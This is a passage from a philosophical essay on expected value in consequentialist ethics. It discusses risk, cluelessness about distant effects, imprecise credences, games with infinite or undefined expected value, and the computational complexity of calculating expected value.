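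Peterson proposed treating risk as a separate moral consideration alongside well-being and equality. An act would be right with respect to risk to the degree that it is likely to have the best results. Andrić and Tanyi object that this gives Jill's safe drug no rightness with respect to risk, and each of the dangerous drugs a rightness of 0.5.

Averages are easiest to defend when the same choice comes up many times. If a hundred doctors in Jill's position prescribed A or C at random, about fifty patients would die and the total value would probably be close to 0. If they all prescribed B, the total would be 7,500. But a society may choose its climate policy only once, and good luck elsewhere may not make up for a catastrophe.

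Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, deny that rationality requires people to rank options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Expected utility theory includes linearity, which implies that raising the chance of a good result from 0 to 10 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 90 to 100 per cent. They prove that linearity follows from the Principal Principle together with chance neutrality, the claim that once it is settled whether something happens, its chance of happening shouldn't matter. They accept the Principal Principle but reject linearity, so they also reject chance neutrality. It seems reasonable to care about chances for their own sake. If two patients need the same kidney, many people would think it better that both had a fair chance of getting it, even though only one can. Consequentialists can accommodate this by counting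 a fair chance as part of what makes an outcome good.

### An estimate of actual value

Expected value might also be a sensible guide to a single choice because it estimates the act's actual value. In the drug case, Jill's estimate for B is exactly right, while her estimate of 0 for A is wrong by 100 either way. The act with the highest estimated value need not be the one most likely to be best, so Jill can care about actual value and still choose a drug she knows isn't the best. This explanation assumes that there is an actual value to estimate, and it may be impossible to settle on an estimate when an act has distant and unknown effects.

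Andrew Bacon argued in 2022 that surprisingly many decision theories have no account of actual value, which he describes roughly as a measure of the good results an act would in fact bring about. He showed how to restate Robert Stalnaker's decision theory so that it recommends the act with the highest expected actual value. He also argued that no quantity could play the role of actual value in Richard Jeffrey's theory.

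Stalnaker's theory uses the probability that a result would follow if the agent performed the act, whereas Jeffrey's uses the probability of the result given that the agent performs it. Suppose a pill makes people better off by 5 whether or not they are seriously ill, but people mostly take it when they are. Being ill is worth −50 without the pill and −45 with it, and being healthy is worth 0 without it and 5 with it. The probability of being ill is 80 per cent for someone who takes the pill and 10 per cent for someone who doesn't. On Jeffrey's calculation, taking the pill is worth (0.8 × −45) + (0.2 × 5) = −35, and not taking it is worth −5. Taking the pill would be better by 5 in either case, so these numbers can't be estimates of what each choice would bring about. For the usual expected value formula to estimate actual value, its P(o | A) must therefore stand for Stalnaker's probability.

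Bacon's account also relies on the facts about untaken options that Hajek finds dubious. If there are no such facts, there is nothing to estimate, at least for the options the agent turns down.

Even if there is an actual value to estimate, knowing the best estimate isn't enough to decide how much to worry about being wrong. A cautious person can agree that policy A has an estimated value of 20 and still choose C, because the estimate for A could be 120 too high and the estimate for C can't be wrong.

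## What happens to expected value when distant effects are unknown?

The calculations so far cover only the near results, such as whether John recovers or how many miners drown. But an act's outcome also includes the lives of people not yet born. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that consequentialism fails because nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences.

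### Why nobody knows which act is actually best

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) describes someone who pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. Many of these differences will matter more than the help did.

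MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out Lenman's argument. Many of the most important acts directly change who is born, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly. The foreseeable consequences of these acts are a tiny part of the actual ones. So if rightness depends on actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. Lenman uses Hitler as an example. Starting the Holocaust vastly changed who was later born, so on the actual-consequence view it is almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly. But people do know that he did, so Lenman concludes that the view is false.

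Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects might fade until they hardly matter, and Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows from one generation to the next. The good and bad effects also cancel only in part. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 and has 10,000 later effects, each independently as likely to be worth +1 as −1. The total of these later effects will be about 80 away from zero on average, and the chance that they cancel exactly is less than 1 per cent. The probability that helping turns out better than walking on is about 50.4 per cent, and it gets closer to 50 per cent as the number of effects grows.

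A defender of actual consequences can accept this ignorance. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) says that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. The comparison is fair when the question is whether the theory is true, but most people are much surer that Hitler acted wrongly than they are of any theory that implies nobody could know this.

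### The symmetry reply

Someone who judges acts by expected value doesn't need to know how the distant future will turn out. Let E and F be two possible futures. Perhaps helping the old lady would lead to E and walking on would lead to F, or perhaps it is the other way round. If q is the probability of the first possibility and r the probability of the second, these futures contribute the following to the expected difference between helping and walking on:

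q × [V(E) − V(F)] + r × [V(F) − V(E)] = (q − r) × [V(E) − V(F)]

If q and r are equal, the contribution is 0, however much better one future is than the other. If the same holds for every such pair, only the foreseeable effects are left, and helping is better by 1. Comparing two acts requires only the difference between them, not a list of every outcome. The reply also correctly implies that Hitler acted wrongly, because he had every reason to expect mass death and no reason to expect distant benefits that would make up for it.

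According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Lenman answers that the only justification for choosing by expected value would be that doing so leads to the best actual results, and nobody can know whether it does. This is a serious problem for consequentialists who treat actual value as the criterion of rightness and expected value as a decision procedure. They could reply that the unknown effects of adopting the procedure are as likely to be good as bad, but that reply already relies on expected value. Jackson doesn't face this problem, because he makes expected value the criterion of rightness.

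Another worry is that a benefit of 1 is a weak reason to act when the unknown stakes are so much larger. The MIT notes answer that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. That seems right, since the old lady needs help just as much whatever happens in the twenty-fifth century.

### Is it reasonable to treat the unknown effects as equally likely?

The symmetry reply assumes that q and r are equal, and the only reason to think so is that nothing favours either possibility. It therefore relies on some form of the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities that their evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it gives inconsistent answers. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book has a cover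 of a single colour. The probability that the book is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you divide them into ten colours.

Without a principle like this, it is hard to criticise a person who is 90 per cent sure, for no reason, that helping the old lady leads to the better future. If the two futures differ in value by 1,000, this hunch adds (0.9 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 800 to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, which far outweighs the benefit to the old lady.

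Greaves replies that the book example refutes only an unrestricted principle. Everyone relies on indifference when they assign an even chance of heads to a coin they know nothing about, and medical researchers do something similar when they begin a statistical analysis without favouring any hypothesis. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks the old lady is a clear case for applying it. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. This answers the book example well, because "red" and "not red" can't be paired like these stories. Swapping the two acts turns each story about the future into its counterpart, however finely we divide the possibilities.

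Mason (2004) is less optimistic in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*. She thinks the principle has no independent defence, but that practical rationality requires it. If so, cluelessness is a problem for everyone, not just consequentialists, though that doesn't make the principle true. Hajek argues that the principle has serious problems besides the well-known ones.

### When the reasons don't mirror each other

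Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. She thinks a different kind, complex cluelessness, is a real problem. It arises when we have some reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better than the other's, some reason to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also affects population size. The survivors may have children of their own, and lower child mortality affects how many children other parents have. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both for and against thinking this is good. Emily Clough has also raised the concern that outside funding of health services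 could weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. The arguments on either side are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

A slight systematic tendency can matter a great deal. If each of the 10,000 later effects in the earlier example had a 51 per cent chance of being good, their total would average +200 and would be positive about 98 per cent of the time. Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds in *Clues for Consequentialists* that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that Lenman is therefore too pessimistic. This helps only where the direction of the tendency is known, because if each effect had a 49 per cent chance of being good, the total would average −200.

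Suppose a donation has a near benefit of 10 and changes the probability of a distant good worth 1,000 by Δp. The expected difference between donating and not donating is then 10 + (1,000 × Δp). The donor's evidence supports only a range for Δp, from −0.02 to +0.02, and no single value within it.

| Change in probability | Expected far effect | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −20 | −10 |
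| −0.01 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +10 |
| +0.01 | +10 | +20 |
| +0.02 | +20 | +30 |

The expected difference could be anything from −10 to +30, so the evidence doesn't settle whether donating is better. The midpoint is +10, but using it means assuming that the opposing arguments are equally strong. Either a near benefit of more than 20 or evidence that Δp is above −0.01 would show that donating is better.

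### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Many decision theorists hold that a rational person always has exact probabilities. On this view, the donor should make a judgement about Δp and act on it. One donor might settle on −0.015 and keep the money, while another with the same evidence settles on +0.005 and gives it away. Greaves allows that this may be the correct account, but she explores an alternative on which the donor's state of mind is a set of probability functions, one for each assignment of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Philosophers call these imprecise credences. She considers three rules for acting on them:

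- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Both donating and not donating are permissible.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function in the set. Neither option is permissible.
- On the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible if it does best on every function, definitely impermissible if it fails to do best on every function, and otherwise indeterminate. It is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

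Greaves prefers the third rule because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. She compares the liberal rule to the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good meals because it had no reason to prefer either. A sensible person would simply pick a meal, but the donor's choice seems more troubling.

However, a defender of the liberal rule can point to a difference between the two cases. One extra mouthful in either meal would settle the ass's choice. An extra benefit of 1 from the donation would not settle the donor's, because it would only move the range to between −9 and +31. The donor's options are therefore not equally good, even if both are permissible.

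Greaves also notes that choosing a job, having children or going to war can involve the same kind of conflicting reasons, yet most people don't find such choices paralysing. She suggests that the discomfort over donations may be excessive or have some other source. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches an account without imprecise credences. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

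### When the average doesn't exist

Even when the probabilities are known exactly, an option may have no finite expected value. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A 1 per cent chance of playing then has the same expected value as a 90 per cent chance.

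The Pasadena game has no expected value. Its payoffs alternate between gains and losses, starting with 2, −2 and 8/3, and have the same probabilities as before. Its expected value would be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, but the total depends on the order in which the terms are added. Adding them in the order shown gives about 0.69, and taking two gains for every loss gives about 1.04. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

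Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that a problem similar to the one in these games affects all real choices. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. The second assumption rules out the discounting of later results that is common in reinforcement learning. He describes a possible future in which life spreads through space in clusters. The expansion of the universe eventually isolates them, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster may die out or found another, and founding another is at least as likely. Life in the clusters may be good or bad on average.

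Wilkinson represents the total value of such a future, v, with a distribution he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

Here a and b are positive constants. Every possible total is finite, but the probabilities of enormous totals shrink so slowly that the good totals contribute +∞ to the expected value and the bad ones −∞, so their sum is undefined. Any nonzero chance of such a future makes the expected value of every available act undefined too. We then can't use expected value to rank saving a child above doing nothing, or even to judge two breakfast cereals with identical prospects equally good.

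A critic could object that the model is too speculative, and that its tails depend on a delicate balance between the rates at which clusters die out and reproduce. If clusters die out faster than they reproduce, the expected number of cluster-years starting from one cluster is finite and equals 1 divided by the difference between the two rates. A death rate of 2 per cent a year and a reproduction rate of 1 per cent give 100 cluster-years. But this number grows without limit as the rates approach each other, and nobody knows what the rates are. Someone who spreads their probability smoothly over rates close to balance still gets an infinite average. To avoid the problem this way, they would have to rule out such rates completely, which seems overconfident.

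The symmetry reply also faces a problem here, because two infinite or undefined quantities don't cancel. The actual-consequence view avoids this problem. If every possible total is finite, one act can still be better than another in fact, though nobody could know which.

### Extending expected value

One possible solution is to be sensitive to risk by giving extreme outcomes less weight. For example, replacing each value with its cube root, so that 1,000,000 counts as 100, would give the Aquila game an average of 0. But saving a life would then count for less when a great many other people were already living well.

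Wilkinson would rather extend expected value than replace it. One existing proposal compares the worst result of one act with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on, and averages the differences. This correctly favours saving the child, since every result is better by the value of the child's life. But it can't compare acts that change the chance of human extinction. Wilkinson's own solution ignores an equal sliver of probability, ε, at the best and worst ends of an act's distribution, and averages what is left:

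IV(A) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v(P) dP

Here v(P) is the value a fraction P of the way along the distribution, ordered from worst to best. As ε shrinks, the average for the Aquila game stays at 0 because the good and bad results balance at every step. With the child's life added, the average equals the value of that life. A version that compares two acts directly can also handle changes in the risk of extinction.

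One drawback of the theory is that mixing two options with the same third possibility, at the same probability, can change how they compare. Another is that it implies that if the long-term future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in humanity's chance of reaching it, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this second consequence, and he accepts that his theory might also fail under more complicated models of the future.

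This makes complex cluelessness harder to escape. In the donation example, a near benefit of more than 20 would have settled the choice. On Wilkinson's theory, no finite near benefit would settle it if the evidence left open whether donating made a good long-term future more or less likely. The person at the roadside can still compare her two acts, and should help the old lady, as long as her evidence about the distant future is the same whether she helps or walks on. The donor has evidence about the distant future but can't tell whether it favours donating, so replacing actual value with expected value doesn't tell her what to do.

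## Is expected value easier for a person to work out than actual value?

Some consequentialists turned to expected value hoping that people could use it. People usually can't tell which of their options would in fact have the best results, so a theory that requires them to choose that option seems to give them no usable guidance. Feldman calls this the objection from impracticality. It depends on the demand that a moral theory be usable. Graham (2019), in a review of Holly Smith's *Making Morality Work*, attributes that demand to the thought that ethics, unlike other parts of philosophy, is inherently practical.

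Feldman isn't convinced that the objection has any force, because he accepts Bales's answer that a criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure. He argues that people who think it does have force gain nothing by moving to expected value, because expected value is even harder to work out.

### The hope

Smart spoke of probable benefit because we have only probable beliefs about the effects of our acts. Timmons was more explicit about usability in a 2002 textbook, where he requires a moral theory to supply a procedure that people, despite their limitations, can use when they deliberate. He says that actual utility fails this test, but that people can apparently calculate expected utility, at least in many cases.

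Timmons's example is a charity event that the organisers can hold indoors or outdoors. Feldman reports the values as +2,000, +400 and −80 and the probabilities as 0.2 and 0.8. Presumably an outdoor event is worth 2,000 if the day is dry and −80 if it rains, an indoor event is worth 400 either way, and the probability of rain is 0.8. The outdoor event then has an expected value of (0.2 × 2,000) + (0.8 × −80) = 336, which is less than 400, so the organisers should hold the event indoors. The sum is easy because Timmons has already reduced the choice to two options and two kinds of weather and supplied all the numbers.

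### Dr. Jill tries the procedure

"Maximise expected utility" states a condition that an act either meets or doesn't. To turn it into something a person could follow, Feldman writes out nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. List your alternatives.
2. List all the possible outcomes of the first alternative.
3. Write down the value of each outcome.
4. Write down each outcome's probability, given the act and your evidence.
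5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products to get the expected utility of the first alternative.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other alternative.
8. Identify the acts with the highest expected utility.
9. Perform one of them.

In the drug case, Jill has four options and at most two outcomes for each, so she could work out the expected values in a minute. A real doctor would be stuck at step 1, listing the options. Feldman found a website that listed at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and a doctor could prescribe any of them, in various doses and combinations. With 24,000 drugs, there are about 288 million possible pairs (24,000 × 23,999 ÷ 2) and about 2.3 trillion combinations of three. Writing down one pair per second, a doctor would need about nine years without stopping to list the pairs.

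Suppose she considers only the most salient treatments. At step 2 she has to list the possible outcomes of the first treatment. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out, for all she knows, and there are at least thousands of these, perhaps infinitely many. In one of them, she prescribes aspirin, but her patient loses the bottle and takes another painkiller. By morning he feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler, but one of whose victims would have become even worse.

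Step 3 requires a number for the value of this outcome. Jill doesn't know its true value, and philosophers don't agree on a theory that would supply it. She can't use the value she believes the outcome has, because she has never thought about it. Her evidence may support some particular value, but she can't tell what that value is. Step 4 raises the same problems for probabilities. The probabilities for each treatment must also add up to 1, which is easy to get wrong. In the figures Feldman made up to illustrate the task, the first twelve probabilities already add up to 1.04, with about a thousand outcomes still to come.

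The remaining steps are arithmetic. With a thousand outcomes for each pair of drugs, Jill would have to do 288 billion multiplications. Feldman thinks her patient would die before she finished evaluating a single treatment. A computer could do these multiplications in minutes if somebody supplied the numbers, but some expected-value calculations are too large for any computer.

### Is this harder than finding actual value?

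Feldman calls working out the actual value of one's options a daunting task, and working out their expected value "double-daunting". To work out actual value, Jill would need to know what her options are, what each would lead to until the end of time, and how good that would be. Working out expected value would require her to list the possible outcomes of each option, find a value and a probability for each outcome, multiply the two, and add up the products for each option.

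Expected value does require more numbers than actual value. If each treatment has a thousand possible outcomes, Jill needs two thousand numbers per treatment, a probability and a value for each outcome, instead of one. But the number of inputs is a poor measure of difficulty, because the one number she needs for actual value is the value of an outcome she can't identify. In the game with the die under the cup, the player can't find the actual value of paying without lifting the cup, but can work out the expected value in a few seconds.

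Feldman's comparison runs together three obstacles, and the move to expected value affects each of them differently.

| Obstacle | Finding actual value | Finding expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information about the future | The agent must know what each act would lead to | The agent needs only probabilities based on her evidence or beliefs |
| Missing numbers | One value for each act | A value and a probability for each possible outcome of each act |
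| Labour of calculation | Compare one value per act | Multiply and add for every act, then compare the totals |

Using expected value removes the first obstacle but makes the other two worse. If the probabilities have to be objective chances, part of the first obstacle remains, because agents seldom know those chances. The expected value of the die game is easy to work out because the die's shape determines the probabilities and there are only two products to add. The donor who can't tell whether saving children's lives will make the distant future better or worse faces the second obstacle. She can't do the calculation because her evidence doesn't give her the numbers.

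Feldman makes the third obstacle look larger than it is by requiring a separate entry for every possible world. Jill can group outcomes into one entry without losing accuracy. Suppose a treatment gives John a 0.3 chance of recovering within a week, worth 100, and a 0.2 chance of recovering within a month, worth 90. These outcomes contribute 30 + 18 = 48 to its expected value. Jill gets the same 48 if she treats recovery as a single outcome with a probability of 0.5 and a weighted average value of 96. She still has to know that average, so grouping reduces the labour but makes the value at step 3 harder to find.

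A more drastic way to shorten the list is to count fewer things as consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible view, which its author thinks nobody has developed, on which only proximate consequences matter. On this view, as in the law on causation, an act's consequences stop where another person's voluntary act or a coincidence intervenes. Jill could then ignore the crimes of a child her patient might one day have. But a pharmacist could also ignore the murder that a customer has told him he is planning, which is a serious drawback. The restriction would also help people who judge acts by actual value, so it gives no reason to prefer expected value.

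### Would rough estimates be enough?

Smart knew that exact calculation was usually impossible. For example, giving Smith an ice cream may bring him pleasure or toothache, and may make a bystander pleased for him or envious. Smart assigned these results probabilities such as 4/5 and 2/5, but admitted how hard it would be to do this for real moral choices. He said utilitarians still needed a good way to measure objective probability.

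Smart's defence was that people make prudent decisions all the time without exact probabilities. Somebody choosing a job or a house relies on rough estimates of what is likely, and he saw no reason to demand more precision in ethics. He suggested that when we can't tell whether a small but probable benefit is better than a large but improbable one, we may have to toss a penny. In other cases, he wrote, "our imprecise methods must just serve their turn".

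The analogy works well for choices like Jill's, which mostly concern one patient over a few weeks. It works less well for the donor, because people learn to make prudent decisions partly by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and nobody will ever see how her donation affects the distant future.

Feldman has a different reply. Philosophers introduced expected utility because people don't know enough to identify the act with the highest actual utility. If defenders of expected utility now allow guesses and rough methods, defenders of actual utility can allow them too. They can say that the right act is the one with the best results, and that people who don't know which act that is may estimate, guess or flip a coin.

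This answers anyone who thinks usability alone favours expected value as the criterion of rightness. But the two sides aren't quite as equal as Feldman suggests, because it matters what people are trying to estimate. If Jill guesses which drug would have the best results, she will gamble on A or C, but if she estimates how good each drug's results would be, she will prescribe B. Those estimates are the drugs' expected values, so a defender of actual value who wants to advise her sensibly must, in effect, tell her to estimate expected value.

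When Feldman presented his paper at a conference, Elizabeth Harman suggested that people might be good at seeing which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it. Feldman took her to mean that someone could look at a long list of values and probabilities and intuit the answer, which he thought only a mathematical savant might be able to do. A more modest version of her suggestion is plausible, since most people who hear about the drug case see immediately that Jill should prescribe B, without assigning any numbers. But they can do this because the case is simple, and the ability is of little help when there are a thousand possible outcomes.

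Jill could also ask someone better at the calculation. Feldman says this gives expected value no advantage, since a trusted sage might equally tell her which act has the highest actual utility. He is right in principle, but in practice a hospital can hire a statistician to calculate expected value, while nobody it could hire knows how each act will actually turn out.

### Are the materials within reach?

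Another reply is that expected value at least depends on something the agent has. Oddie and Menzies make this claim for K-value, which averages an agent's hypotheses about the objective chances. They call their rule practical because it uses only materials "accessible to the mind of an ordinary agent". Feldman answers that we might as well tell untalented people to carve statues as beautiful as Michelangelo's *David*, since they can easily get a chisel, a hammer and a block of stone.

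He exaggerates when he adds that K-value would require infinitely many calculations, one for each possible level of probability. If Jill's credence is spread evenly over every chance of a cure from 0.2 to 0.6, there are infinitely many hypotheses, but their average is the midpoint, 0.4. The comparison with sculpture is fairer for the earlier steps. Jill has her patient's notes and everything she learned in medical school, but she may have no idea what probability they jointly support.

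So the reply is correct about the first obstacle, because Jill doesn't lack anything that only the future will reveal, but it doesn't show that she can overcome the other two. The reply also matters only to people who, unlike Zimmerman, chose expected value because they thought it was easy to use.

### Feldman's two levels

Feldman's own proposal, in *True and Useful* (2012), is that a normative theory needs two levels. A criterion gives people their objective obligations, and a practical principle gives subjective obligations to people who lack the information to apply the criterion. In his post *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012), Richard Chappell says Feldman holds that any theory, consequentialist or not, needs both levels if it gives moral weight to facts people may not know. For instance, someone with a duty to keep promises may have forgotten what she promised. Chappell finds it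 hard to imagine a plausible theory that gives such facts no weight.

Feldman sets five conditions for matching a practical principle to a theory. One is that the principle must give helpful advice. "Maximise utility" doesn't, because a perplexed person would agree with it and then ask which option does that. "Try to maximise utility" is no better for Jill if trying means doing what she believes will have the best results, since she doesn't believe this of any particular drug. Feldman thinks "maximise expected utility" often fails too, for the reasons he gave in 2006. People who follow the practical principle must also be free from blame for the act itself, though they may still deserve blame for failing to learn something earlier.

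Feldman replaces the formula with an imagined Moral Guide, who understands utilitarianism and is calm and methodical, but has no more information than the person asking for help. That person needn't list all her options. If she has to pick a number between one and a million, she can describe the options as a group and consider that she has no reason to think any number would do more good than the others. Jill could likewise dismiss most of the 24,000 drugs together, because she has no reason to think they would help John. This makes the Guide's advice much easier to follow, but it also weakens Feldman's earlier argument, because someone following the nine steps could group her options in the same way.

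The Guide also takes the person's moral outlook as given. If someone is recklessly willing to take risks, the Guide doesn't comment on that policy and explains what they subjectively ought to do, given their views. Chappell objects to this in *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012). He thinks that people with unreasonable views ought to revise them, and that instructions even the most incompetent person could follow would often require people to act badly. He prefers instructions for a reasonably competent person, such as what to do if the evidence supports a credence between 0.2 and 0.4. People can often judge their evidence that precisely, but Chappell also doubts that "maximise expected utility" is the right instruction for people with limited abilities.

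His objection is convincing when the doctor is reckless, because the Guide might help her gamble with a patient's life. It is less convincing when the doctor means well but is bad at judging evidence. She may accept that she ought to respond correctly to her evidence and still not know which drug to prescribe.

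## How much computation does an exact expected value take?

Even if Dr. Jill were given every probability and value she needs, she might be unable to calculate the expected value of her options, because a short description can allow for an enormous number of outcomes. A page of medical facts about one patient may leave open more possibilities than any computer could go through one by one, and some problems probably have no exact method that avoids that much work.

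### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they require, mainly time and memory. Time is counted in steps because seconds depend on the machine. As Stenseke explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the step counts of any two reasonable kinds of computer differ by at most a polynomial amount, so the classification is the same for both. Most results concern the worst case, the number of steps needed for the hardest input of a given size.

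A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n or n². It is intractable if the number grows faster than any polynomial, for example as 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, 2ⁿ steps take about one second when n is 30, 37 years when n is 60 and 40 trillion years when n is 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle an n only about ten larger in the same time.

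Four classes of problem matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is whether any combination of true and false facts satisfies a logical formula.
- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many solutions there are.
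- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A #P-complete problem is also NP-hard, because someone who can count the solutions can tell whether there are any. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

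### When the outcomes are already listed

Finding the act with the highest expected value is easy if a table lists every outcome of every act, with its probability and value. With n acts and o outcomes for each, Stenseke counts about n × o steps. Maximin takes about as many, since it requires searching the same table for each act's worst outcome. Finding the best act from a list of actual values takes only about n steps, but a computer can handle the extra steps unless the table is too long to write down.

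Stenseke shows how quickly such a table grows when an agent can combine actions. To separate this problem from uncertainty, he imagines an oracle that immediately gives the value of any plan the agent asks about. The agent can't perform the same action twice. If a plan's value can differ from the sum of its actions' values, as when two good drugs interact badly, the agent has to ask about every plan. The number of plans depends on how many actions a plan can contain and whether their order matters.

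| Available actions | Up to two actions, any order | Any number of actions, any order | Any number of actions, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The second column grows roughly as n², which is tractable. The third equals 2ⁿ − 1, and the fourth grows in proportion to n! (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). For Feldman's 24,000 drugs, the number of possible combinations has 7,225 digits.

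This result gives no reason to prefer actual value to expected value. Even though the oracle removes all uncertainty about what each plan would bring about, the agent still can't find the best plan in time. The result also depends on the values having no pattern. An agent who skips a plan can't rule out that it was the best, because the values of the other plans give no information about it. At the other extreme, if the values of actions add up, the agent can go through the list once and include every action with a positive value. Most real choices lie in between. For example, some drugs interact, but a doctor who knows which ones do can ignore nearly all combinations.

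### Three coins

Another difficulty arises even with only one act to evaluate. Suppose that three fair coins, hidden under a cup, determine whether each of three claims about a patient, x₁, x₂ and x₃, is true. A treatment is worth 100 if two conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. The conditions are that x₁ or x₂ is true, and that x₁ is false or x₃ is true.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Value |
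|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| True | True | False | Yes | No | 0 |
| True | False | True | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| True | False | False | Yes | No | 0 |
| False | True | True | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| False | True | False | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| False | False | True | No | Yes | 0 |
| False | False | False | No | Yes | 0 |

The treatment works in four of the eight equally likely cases, so its expected value is 4/8 × 100 = 50. With n coins and a longer list of conditions, there are 2ⁿ cases. If the treatment works in S of them, then

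EV = 100 × S / 2ⁿ, so S = EV × 2ⁿ / 100

Anyone who knows the expected value can therefore work out S with one multiplication and one division. A fast method for finding expected values would also give a fast way to count the solutions of a logical formula, which is a #P-complete problem. This argument is a reduction, which shows that one problem is hard by showing that a quick solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Counting remains #P-complete even if each condition mentions only two facts, as in this example, although it is then easy to find out whether the treatment could work at all.

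Calculating the actual value requires more information than calculating the expected value, because you have to see the coins, but it can take far less computation. If x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false, a single pass through the conditions shows that the treatment is worth 100. With 100 coins and 300 conditions, finding the actual value would take 300 checks, whereas finding the expected value by going through every case would mean checking about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases.

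This supports Feldman's view that expected value is harder to work out. Jill can group the outcomes by whether the treatment works, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because she still has to find the probability that it works.

She only has to choose between treatments, but a fast way to choose would also give her a fast way to calculate the exact expected value. Suppose she could quickly tell whether the treatment has a higher expected value than a safe alternative, whatever the safe one was worth. She could compare it with an alternative worth 50, then with one worth 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. The possible expected values are 100/2ⁿ apart, so after about n comparisons only one would be left. Kwisthout (2007) places the general version of this yes-or-no question, whether a probability exceeds a given threshold, in a class called PP. Problems complete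 for PP are at least as hard as those in NP.

Maximin does not require this counting. The treatment fails if any one of its conditions fails, so the list of conditions is enough to show that its worst result is 0. Someone who turned to expected value because maximin is too cautious would have to do a harder calculation.

The example takes so much computation because all its facts combine to determine a single result. Suppose instead that a hospital treats 100 patients and each patient's result depends on three coins of their own. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the expected total is the sum of the patients' expected values, which can be calculated from 8 × 100 = 800 cases. The sum is correct even if some patients share coins. A utilitarian who adds up well-being can therefore consider people one at a time, although each person's expected well-being may still be hard to calculate.

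### Facts that depend on one another

Unlike the coins, most facts about a patient are not independent. A Bayesian network is a graph that records which variables depend directly on which, together with the probabilities of each variable given the ones it depends on. Stenseke gives an example with eight yes-or-no variables about a runaway trolley, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, and whether someone pulls a lever. Listing the probability of every combination would take 255 numbers (there are 256 combinations, and the last probability follows from the rest). The network needs only 22, because each variable depends directly on at most three others.

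A network makes it practical to write the probabilities down, but using them can still be hard. Working out the probability of one variable from the network and any evidence is called inference. An example is finding how likely the trolley is to hit people, given that it is a public holiday. Gregory Cooper proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard when the network can have any structure. According to Stenseke, Roth showed more precisely in 1996 that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the cases in which the coin treatment works. Finding an expected value is at least as hard, because if an act is worth 100 when it cures the patient and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is 100 times the probability of a cure.

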